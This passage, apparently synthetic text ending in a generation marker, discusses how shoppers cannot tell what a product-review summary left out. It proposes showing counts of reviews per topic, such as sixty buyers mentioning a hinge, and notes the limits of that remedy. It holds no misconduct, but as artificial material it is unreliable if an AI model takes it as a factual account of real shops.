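Shoppers cannot tell from the links what the summary left out. The shop would have to show how many reviews mention each common topic, including topics the summary omits. A simple word count would show that sixty buyers mentioned the hinge. The counts take up space on the page, and many shoppers will not look at them. Shoppers who open the links may still find nothing wrong with a reworded review, since it contains a real buyer's opinion and supports the claim beside the link.
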